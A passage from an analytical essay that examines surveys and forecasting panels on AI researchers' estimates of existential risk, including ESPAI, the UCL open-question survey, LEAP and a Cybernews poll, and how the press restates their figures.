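This cut removed 23% of the responses, a large share. Grace had criticised a rival survey led from University College London partly because it apparently left out 20% of its completed questionnaires. But there is good reason to remove people who never belonged to the sampling frame, and doing so needn't change the response rate much. If 23% of the invitations were also sent by mistake, about 15,300 genuine ones remain, and the 1,580 remaining responses are still 10% of that number.

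On the general version, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more respondents give the higher answer. If two dozen of the 1,489 respondents in the fourth round had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. "About half gave 10% or more" is a steadier description than either median. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so part of the change could come from a difference in who answered.

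The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to either, but they show that many researchers took the danger seriously well before the headlines of September 2026. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on.

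The fourth round also asked how much concern other AI risks deserve over the next thirty years. Of those who answered, 83% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Respondents could express extreme concern about every risk on the list, so these percentages don't show which one they would rank first, but they don't support the claim that extinction is most researchers' main worry.

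### Two dates for what should be almost the same event

ESPAI's forecasts of dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The HLMI question is about every task, while another is about when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do each of them better and more cheaply than people. Both are about what is feasible, not what employers will do.

In the fourth round, respondents put the date by which there is an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2042, and the same date for the automation of all occupations at 2098, 56 years later. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should come no later than the first. It might even come earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't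 know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, summed up the 2023 round as "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". A campaigner could accurately quote 2042 and a sceptic 2098 from the same researchers.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Its suggested summary of the 2023 survey combines the answers to the two questions and gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty more honestly than a median year, but it averages the contradictory answers to the two questions without resolving the contradiction.

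Since changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves a forecast by half a century, most respondents probably don't have a settled forecast before the survey, but work one out when asked and are influenced by the wording. The probabilities of catastrophe look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% on every version of the question since 2016, but the three versions all name extinction and are far more alike than the two questions about dates. Nobody knows what the median would be if AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in a very different way, as it did for dates when it asked about occupations.

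### The criticisms and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich is a well-established machine-learning researcher and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the five conferences. He declined AI Impacts' 2023 invitation to take its survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom.

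Dietterich thinks the questions lead respondents towards catastrophe. His refusal also shows that people who dislike the questions may be missing from the results.

Grace answered the charge of leading questions in the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which she published in October 2025. She wrote that half of the respondents consider everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentions extinction, and that the more direct extinction question comes last. If the questions annoyed sceptics, many would probably quit partway. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, and respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. These figures are good evidence that few people quit in annoyance, but they don't show that the questions had no effect on people's estimates. A person can finish a survey calmly and still give a higher number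 because it asked about extinction.

Grace accepts that some sceptics never start the survey. In the fourth round, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. A tiny informal poll suggested to her that 10% of non-respondents might have stayed out because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high. If 10% did stay out for this reason and would all have put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents think like those who answered, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to 46%. Refusals like Dietterich's, even in fairly large numbers, would therefore not change the result much.

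AI Impacts has ties to people who work on AI safety, and its name could attract respondents who share their fears. In 2022 Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the survey invitations. Some showed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some showed Oxford University, and others showed no organisation. Response rates differed little, and the differences looked like noise to her. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, so it could have missed a familiar logo drawing in some worried researchers while putting off the same number of sceptics.

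Grace's better evidence comes from comparing groups that should differ in how well they know AI Impacts. People who took their first degree in the United States are more likely to recognise it than people who studied in Asia, yet the median estimate was at least 5% in both groups. It was also 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. Critics have also suspected AI Impacts of wanting to please its funders. Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias.

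People may also say 5% when they only mean "very unlikely". Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that a group of respondents gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the question first offered examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted the same way, a 5% risk would become about one in 20 million, which anyone could reasonably call negligible.

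Grace doubts that they would. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave far higher answers, and it would be odd if 50% also stood for a tiny number. If the high figures were a mistake, one would expect people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines to give lower ones, but their answers were similar to the other respondents' or somewhat higher. She adds that only one study has found the effect. These are good arguments against reading every 5% as one in 20 million, but they are weaker against the possibility that many people who answer 5% would be just as happy with 1%. The lightning examples may also have lowered people's answers as artificially as a percentage box raises them, so the experiment doesn't show which format is closer to what people believe.

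Her most effective reply concerns respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which is probably an upper limit on the share of safety specialists in the sample. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire because they fear it, so worried activists can't be the reason that the 2023 median was 5%.

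The 10% median in the fourth round is less secure. Suppose 10.3% of those respondents were also people with a special interest in the subject, and all of them gave 10% or more. Without them, the share giving 10% or more would be 45%, and the median would fall below 10%.

This defence works because many respondents had given the matter almost no thought, which also makes their answers weak evidence about the danger itself. A specialist in image recognition who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines has contributory expertise in machine learning, but her answer to this question is a quick first impression. Such answers do help establish that worry about AI extends well beyond the people who work on safety.

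### How far the missing 90% could move the result

If 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, what share of everyone AI Impacts invited would have done so? Let r be the response rate, s the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and q the unknown share of non-respondents who would have done so. Then

share of all invited = r × s + (1 − r) × q.

The fourth round had r = 0.103 and s = 0.51, so the first term is about 0.05. The overall share is therefore about 5% if no non-respondent would have given 10% or more (q = 0), and about 95% if all of them would have (q = 1). Without an assumption about the non-respondents, the survey shows only that the share is between 5% and 95%.

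This range is 90 points wide because 90% of the people invited didn't reply, and it would be just as wide if no respondent had been worried. The University College London survey, which people cite against ESPAI, had a 4% response rate, so the same calculation gives a 96-point range for any of its results.

Neither extreme is believable. For the true share to be 5%, every worried author (one who would give 10% or more) would have had to reply, along with only about one in nineteen of the others. No survey of busy people gets a reply from everyone in a group, and most of these people couldn't have known from the invitation that it concerned catastrophe. The upper extreme would require every author who wasn't worried to have replied, along with only a small share of those who were. It is more useful to ask how much more likely worried authors were to reply than the others.

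| How likely worried authors were to reply, compared with others | Share of all invited who are worried |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| 6.5 times as likely | 14% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for ESPAI, but there is some evidence about its size. In 2023, AI Impacts looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Women had responded at 66% of the overall rate, and people whose first degree was from Asia at 84%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Those with Asian degrees gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation slightly lowers the survey's estimates of that risk. Gaps of this size wouldn't change the result much. However, AI Impacts couldn't look up people's opinions, which could matter more than demographics.

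The gap was much larger in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the most worried group was 6.5 times as likely to reply as the least responsive one, though the worried group's members also knew the organisers. Self-selection is stronger still when an event advertises its subject, so AI Impacts has good reason to keep its survey invitation vague. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard poll that asked people who had come to hear about existential risk almost the same question as ESPAI's general version. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023. The wording and answer format differed a little, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the audience's interest in the subject probably explains much of the gap.

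*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. They may be more excited about AI than afraid of it, or they may fear it because they expect it to work, so this bias doesn't necessarily favour the worried.

It seems unlikely that worried authors were more than about three times as likely to reply as other authors, given the vague invitation, the payment and the answers from people who had thought little about the subject. If they weren't, at least a quarter of the authors AI Impacts invited would have given 10% or more, and the true figure could easily be near half. That is too many to dismiss as a fringe, but not enough to say with confidence that most researchers put the risk at 10% or higher. The claim that most put it at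 5% or higher is better supported, because at least half of the respondents did so in every round.

The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes them as researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift that share by almost ten percentage points in either direction.

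The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it. A median leaves out people who refuse to give a number, even though their position is a serious one. These people are probably underrepresented among ESPAI's respondents, since a researcher who thinks such numbers are meaningless has little reason to spend a quarter of an hour on the survey.

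### How campaigners and journalists restate the figures

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the respondents to the 2022 round as "738 attendees" of AI conferences. They were authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The mistake is small, but it misinforms readers about whose opinions these were. It also makes the evidence sound weaker than it was, because conferences also admit recruiters, journalists and students with nothing to present.

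Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* said that "the leading AI scientists" put a 5% chance on AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But publishing one paper at a good conference doesn't make someone a leading scientist. The article also left out disempowerment and applied the 5% to loss of control, although the question that mentioned control had a median answer of 10%. An accurate summary would be that, among the 15% of authors at six leading AI venues who replied, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

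Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a figure closer to the latest data in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), on the Washington State public affairs channel TVW. He put the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts at roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% is right for the fourth round, but respondents were not estimating the chance that AI "kills us all", and the general question didn't include the condition "if we keep building it".

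Grace lists the missing disempowerment clause among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about other problems than about extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. If she is right, the median for "kills us all" would be well below 10%, though nobody knows by how much, because ESPAI has never asked about extinction alone.

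In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents answered one of three versions of the question about extinction. Some critics have wrongly claimed that only a handful of people answered it, because they looked only at the hundred-year version, which about a quarter of respondents saw.

A 2025 paper proposing a treaty on superintelligence made the strongest claim, that there is a "broad consensus in the field". ESPAI doesn't support that phrase if it means that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Nearly three-quarters of respondents in the fourth round gave a catastrophe less than a 25% chance, and the survey had no question about what would happen if someone built superintelligence. If the phrase means only that the risk is worth taking seriously, the survey gives it partial support. Half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But a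 scientific consensus must rest on shared evidence, and similar answers to a questionnaire don't show that respondents reached them that way. Respondents were also divided on how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than at present, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, according to Portfolio.

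## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them

Surveys that ask for the probability of human extinction choose the subject for respondents. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) let AI researchers choose it themselves by asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of those who answered named existential risk. People who think the danger is exaggerated now cite this 3% much as campaigners cite ESPAI's 5% or 10%.

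The UCL team works in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other. The team suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate about AI and wanted to know whether researchers shared their priorities. It also expected researchers' opinions to differ greatly from the public's, which proved only partly true. When they picked harms from a list, AI researchers and members of the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits, with 87% of researchers thinking that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey.

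### Who answered, and how many

O'Donovan's team found people to survey through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before any journal has reviewed them. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language). These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed an invitation and two reminders to 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment.

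This frame is much broader than ESPAI's six publication venues. It includes scientists and engineers who apply AI tools in their own fields, and social scientists who study how people use AI. About a quarter of the respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI. Conflicting newspaper reports about whether "AI researchers" fear extinction may therefore be describing rather different groups of people.

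By the time the survey closed in July 2024, 7,595 people had started it and 5,318 had finished. The team analysed 4,260 of the finished questionnaires. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but it appears right after the number who finished and could easily be mistaken for the completion rate.

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
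| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote something about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

Grace, who leads ESPAI, objected in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for her own 2023 round. Her comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% counts only the questionnaires that UCL analysed, while the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one ESPAI question. Among people who reached the end, the rates were 5.3% and 14%, which is still a large gap, and payment probably explains part of it. Grace also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a response rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. UCL wrote to five times as many, so its rate is low but not bizarre.

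She also complained that the UCL team chose its survey population itself and wasn't transparent about it. She was writing in 2025 about an earlier version, and the March 2026 paper describes the selection clearly enough that this criticism no longer holds. Excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires also looks less suspicious now, since the paper explains that the team kept only those from respondents who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. Her strongest objection is that UCL reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and his colleagues accept that people who wanted to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they don't estimate how far off the results could be.

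O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that ESPAI treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. An open question doesn't suggest any particular danger, so it avoids the problem that led Thomas Dietterich, as he told Scientific American, to refuse ESPAI's invitation. But someone with three serious worries has to leave out two of them, and an answer such as "fake news" doesn't show whether the respondent thinks extinction is impossible or fairly likely.

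### How 3,718 answers became 3%

Ananya Karanam did most of the work of reading and sorting the answers by hand, after topic-modelling software proved unhelpful. The team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper's account of the method mentions no test of whether a second reader, working alone, would have sorted the answers the same way.

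| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

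Before rounding, 3.4% of the researchers, or about 126 people, named existential risk as their greatest worry. More named hype, but existential risk was more than twice as common an answer as having no worries about AI. UCL defined the existential risk category as fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", so it includes more than extinction.

With 51 categories, every share was bound to be small. Even malicious use, the most common worry, came up in only about one answer in ten. Existential risk, at 3.4%, was not far below privacy at 4.0% and bias at 4.5%. Few of the people who cite the 3% as evidence that AI researchers don't care about existential risk would accept that researchers hardly care about privacy or bias.

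The boundaries between categories also affect how many respondents appear to be worried about existential risk. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. ESPAI would count that as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and severe, but UCL put it under disempowerment. Someone who feared that AI would make important decisions without sharing human interests went under alignment and control. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment add up to 12%, though the share of people with at least one of these worries must be somewhat lower if some answers fell into two categories.

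For a fair comparison, worries about how people use AI should be grouped too. O'Donovan and his colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So even with generous grouping, about twice as many researchers worried most about what people do with AI as about advanced AI itself. Some of them had considered the risk from advanced AI. One was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about people using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

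Karanam noticed, however, that few respondents who cited misuse described a specific use. "Bad actors" might mean people who write scam emails or people who build a biological weapon with a model's help. A respondent who had the weapon in mind may have been thinking of a catastrophe as large as any in the existential-risk category.

### One researcher, two honest answers

Suppose a hypothetical computer-vision researcher, Lena, receives both questionnaires in the same year. In ESPAI, she has to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. She has no settled opinion but doesn't think the possibility is remote, so she types 10%. The UCL question is what one thing most worries her about AI. Last month someone used a fake video of her sister to get money from their parents, and Lena knows how easily the technique will spread, so she writes "deepfakes". The UCL team files her answer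 under fraud or misinformation. She is now among both the 97% in the UCL survey who did not name existential risk and the 51% of respondents in ESPAI's latest round who put that risk at 10% or more.

Lena's two answers don't conflict. What worries a person most depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come, whether it's already happening to someone they know, and whether they can do anything about it. ESPAI's general question has no deadline, so Lena's 10% may refer to a catastrophe in 2150. If 51 researchers in a hundred give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 3 of the hundred name it as their greatest worry, then at least 48 give it that chance but, like Lena, don't name it as their greatest worry.

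Lena can sincerely put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud. An economist might doubt this, because a one-in-ten chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 800 million, far more than any wave of fraud could cause. But people don't normally worry in proportion to expected losses. For example, a man can know that heart disease is the thing most likely to kill him and still worry more about the rent.

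I think there is something in the objection all the same, even if it doesn't make the two surveys contradict each other.

Many ESPAI respondents had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines before giving their estimates in the survey. If researchers held such estimates firmly and thought about them often, more than 3% would probably have mentioned the subject in response to UCL's open-ended question. The UCL result is some evidence that researchers hold these estimates loosely, though it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

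Five months after UCL's survey closed, ESPAI's respondents rated several dangers separately, and 46% thought that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys differed in population and wording, but the gap between 46% and UCL's 3.4% or 4.0% is so wide that most of it must come from UCL's respondents being asked for one worry instead of a rating for each.

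### What the 3% refutes

The UCL survey is strong evidence against the claim that extinction is the greatest worry of most AI researchers. Non-response is very unlikely to explain the result. If existential risk were the top worry of half the invited authors, the other half would have to have been about 28 times as likely to reply. With the generous total of 12%, they would still have to have been about seven times as likely. The widest gap in response rates between groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey was smaller than that.

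It is also evidence against presenting the warnings of a few famous scientists as their field's main concern. If a legislator asked AI researchers what worries them, they would probably mention misuse, false information and jobs first.

UCL didn't ask researchers whether existential risk was among their main worries, as opposed to first. ESPAI's 46% suggests that the share who would say yes could be close to half. The 3% has no bearing on whether most researchers think the probability of catastrophe is more than negligible, because an answer like Lena's is compatible with any probability.

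O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). The great majority of them still named something else, so people can evidently expect very powerful AI and worry more about the present.

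The paper also concludes that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. But it mainly shows that researchers have many different worries, and people can disagree while each is quite sure. On the only question where the paper compares "don't know" answers, about which data companies may use to train models, 25% of the British public chose that option, compared with 5% of the researchers.

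### The 3% in the press

According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), Elizabeth Gibney cited the figure in *Nature* on 21 April 2026, in a feature headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" Intelligibberish says the feature contrasts the 3% with the prominence of existential risk in headlines and policy discussions. The figure supports that contrast because it shows that media attention and researchers' priorities differ. But it doesn't show whether the warnings are realistic, since that depends on the evidence for them, and a danger can be real even if it isn't the first thing that comes to a specialist's mind.

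Intelligibberish's headline is wrong because UCL asked researchers what worried them most, and the other 97% may include many people who also worry a good deal about the apocalypse. The article also describes the respondents as "the people with the deepest technical knowledge of these systems", which overstates the expertise of a sample that included social scientists and people who only use AI tools.

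Karanam's article has a similar problem in its title, which continues with "Our survey suggests not". A survey that asks for one worry isn't evidence that researchers are unconcerned about everything else. Karanam is more careful in the text, where she says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because the share was about the same in universities and companies and because a larger group worried about alignment or control. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream.

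News coverage slightly changed other results from the survey. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the 51% expected a system "on par with or better than humans at most tasks". That is a reasonable definition of AGI, but UCL had deliberately not defined the term, so respondents may have had something else in mind. Tech Brew also reported that four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should, a result that deserves as much attention as the 3%.

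### Scaling, ambivalence and regulation

O'Donovan and his colleagues discuss three other surveys that asked about attitudes rather than the probability of catastrophe. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its members. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a study of AI scientists in the *Journal of Risk Research* in October 2025. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* in April 2025.

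| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 members | The route to AGI and the field's priorities | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 authors of AI papers | The risks and benefits of AI | 40.9% saw both as high |
| Pew | 1,013 people whom Pew classed as AI experts | AI's effects on parts of society, and how to govern it | Experts were more optimistic than the public, but both wanted more regulation |

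Sceptics can fairly cite the AAAI result against the claim that scientists expect today's methods, with more computing power and data, to lead straight to superintelligence. It doesn't show that three quarters of AAAI members think AGI is impossible or far away. A member who expects a better method next year would have given the same answer as one who expects it in a century. The result also doesn't show what members think would happen if AGI arrived. In another question, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, so most of them at least saw a choice between the two.

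Bao and her colleagues didn't ask respondents to label themselves. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow similar patterns. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Only 21.2% of the public fell into this group. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, and almost no scientists were indifferent. The risks that ambivalent scientists rated as high may have been lost jobs or false information, so the 40.9% doesn't show that these scientists feared extinction. It does help explain UCL's 87%, because a scientist who sees great benefits and great risks could truthfully say that they balance, and would then be counted with the optimists.

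Campaigners can't use Pew's finding that experts want regulation as proof that those experts fear extinction, since people want rules for many reasons, including privacy and fraud. The finding also means that people who play down the danger can't assume an optimistic expert opposes regulation.

All three surveys were done before March 2026, when the UCL paper discussed them, and Pew's was done before April 2025. UCL's own answers date from June and July 2024, before any of the advances of 2025 and 2026. All the respondents answered before the Hugging Face attack and the resignations and warnings of September 2026, and their worries may have changed since. Nobody has yet repeated UCL's open question with a large sample, so the 3% describes what researchers thought more than two years ago.

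### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The Cybernews poll is recent enough to reflect those events, but it is by far the weakest of these surveys, with only 103 respondents. According to Playtech, 43.7% of them came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America.

When asked about the greatest risk from AI over the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose effects on the structure of society, such as concentrated power and a disrupted economy, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. The sample was small and only ten more people chose misuse than structural effects, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance.

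Cybernews's figure for misaligned AI is about five times the 4.0% that UCL found for alignment and control, but the two surveys collected answers differently. Cybernews offered a few broad options, while UCL sorted free answers into 51 categories, and people report a worry less often when they have to think of it themselves than when they can tick it on a list. Some of the difference may well reflect a rise in fear after the events of 2026, but the two surveys aren't enough to tell how much.

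The poll is more useful for checking whether people like Lena exist, because it asked the same respondents both kinds of question. More than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, but only about two in ten named misaligned AI as the greatest risk. At least half of the first group must therefore have chosen another answer. Some of them may have expected the catastrophe to come from misuse, for instance through a biological weapon.

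Like those in ESPAI, respondents were both hopeful and worried. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to have a good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected a bad one. Yet 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% were calling for a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, wrote that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, which is also correct if the first two groups are added together. He also wrote that unease about the pace of AI was "no longer confined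 to a small group of safety campaigners". A single poll can't show that this changed recently, and four in ten of UCL's respondents had already opposed developing AI as quickly as possible in 2024.

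## Forecasting panels, safety specialists and laboratory staff

Besides researchers who publish AI papers, journalists quote forecasters, full-time safety specialists and employees of the leading AI companies as experts on extinction. These groups' risk estimates range from about one in a thousand to about one in two. Much of that spread depends on how each group was assembled and exactly what its members were asked to estimate.

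### LEAP's ninth wave

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict the future, began a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters about AI. It picks the superforecasters for their record of accurate forecasts rather than their knowledge of AI.

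LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. Its 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. That mixture is sensible for questions about AI's effects on society, but "AI scientist" is the wrong label for more than half of the group.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. The threshold for major harm was $100 billion in damage or 50 deaths, and a single airliner crash can kill several times that many people. Saying that experts expect an AI disaster would therefore be true but could mislead.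 The forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. Insider.gr, a Greek news site, relayed Bloomberg's report of the estimates made without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. The institute's summary gives the estimates for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

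| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The rapid scenario is fairly close to superintelligence, and even there the median expert thinks a catastrophe on this scale probably won't happen. This is some evidence against the claim that experts think superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. It isn't decisive, because LEAP's definition of a catastrophe excludes a future in which machines take control but leave nearly everybody alive. For the same reason, the 5% isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10%. Sudden extinction would count, however, so the median expert's probability of that by 2100 can't be higher than 5%.

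Superforecasters were more worried than experts about an event that kills 50 people and less worried about one that kills 800 million, so they are evidently willing to give high probabilities. They also don't expect powerful AI to arrive later than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The two groups presumably disagree about what happens afterwards. Some panellists wrote that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

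The medians also hide a good deal of disagreement among the experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They added that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI laboratory heads' claims of imminent superintelligence.

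Even the institute misread some of its panel's answers. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented them as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, but the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match for what happened. A panellist who is certain that 70% will choose "moderate" and 20% "rapid" isn't giving rapid progress a 20% chance. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the mistake.

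### The 2022 tournament and what has happened since

LEAP had a predecessor, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields relevant to existential risk made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it asked separately about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

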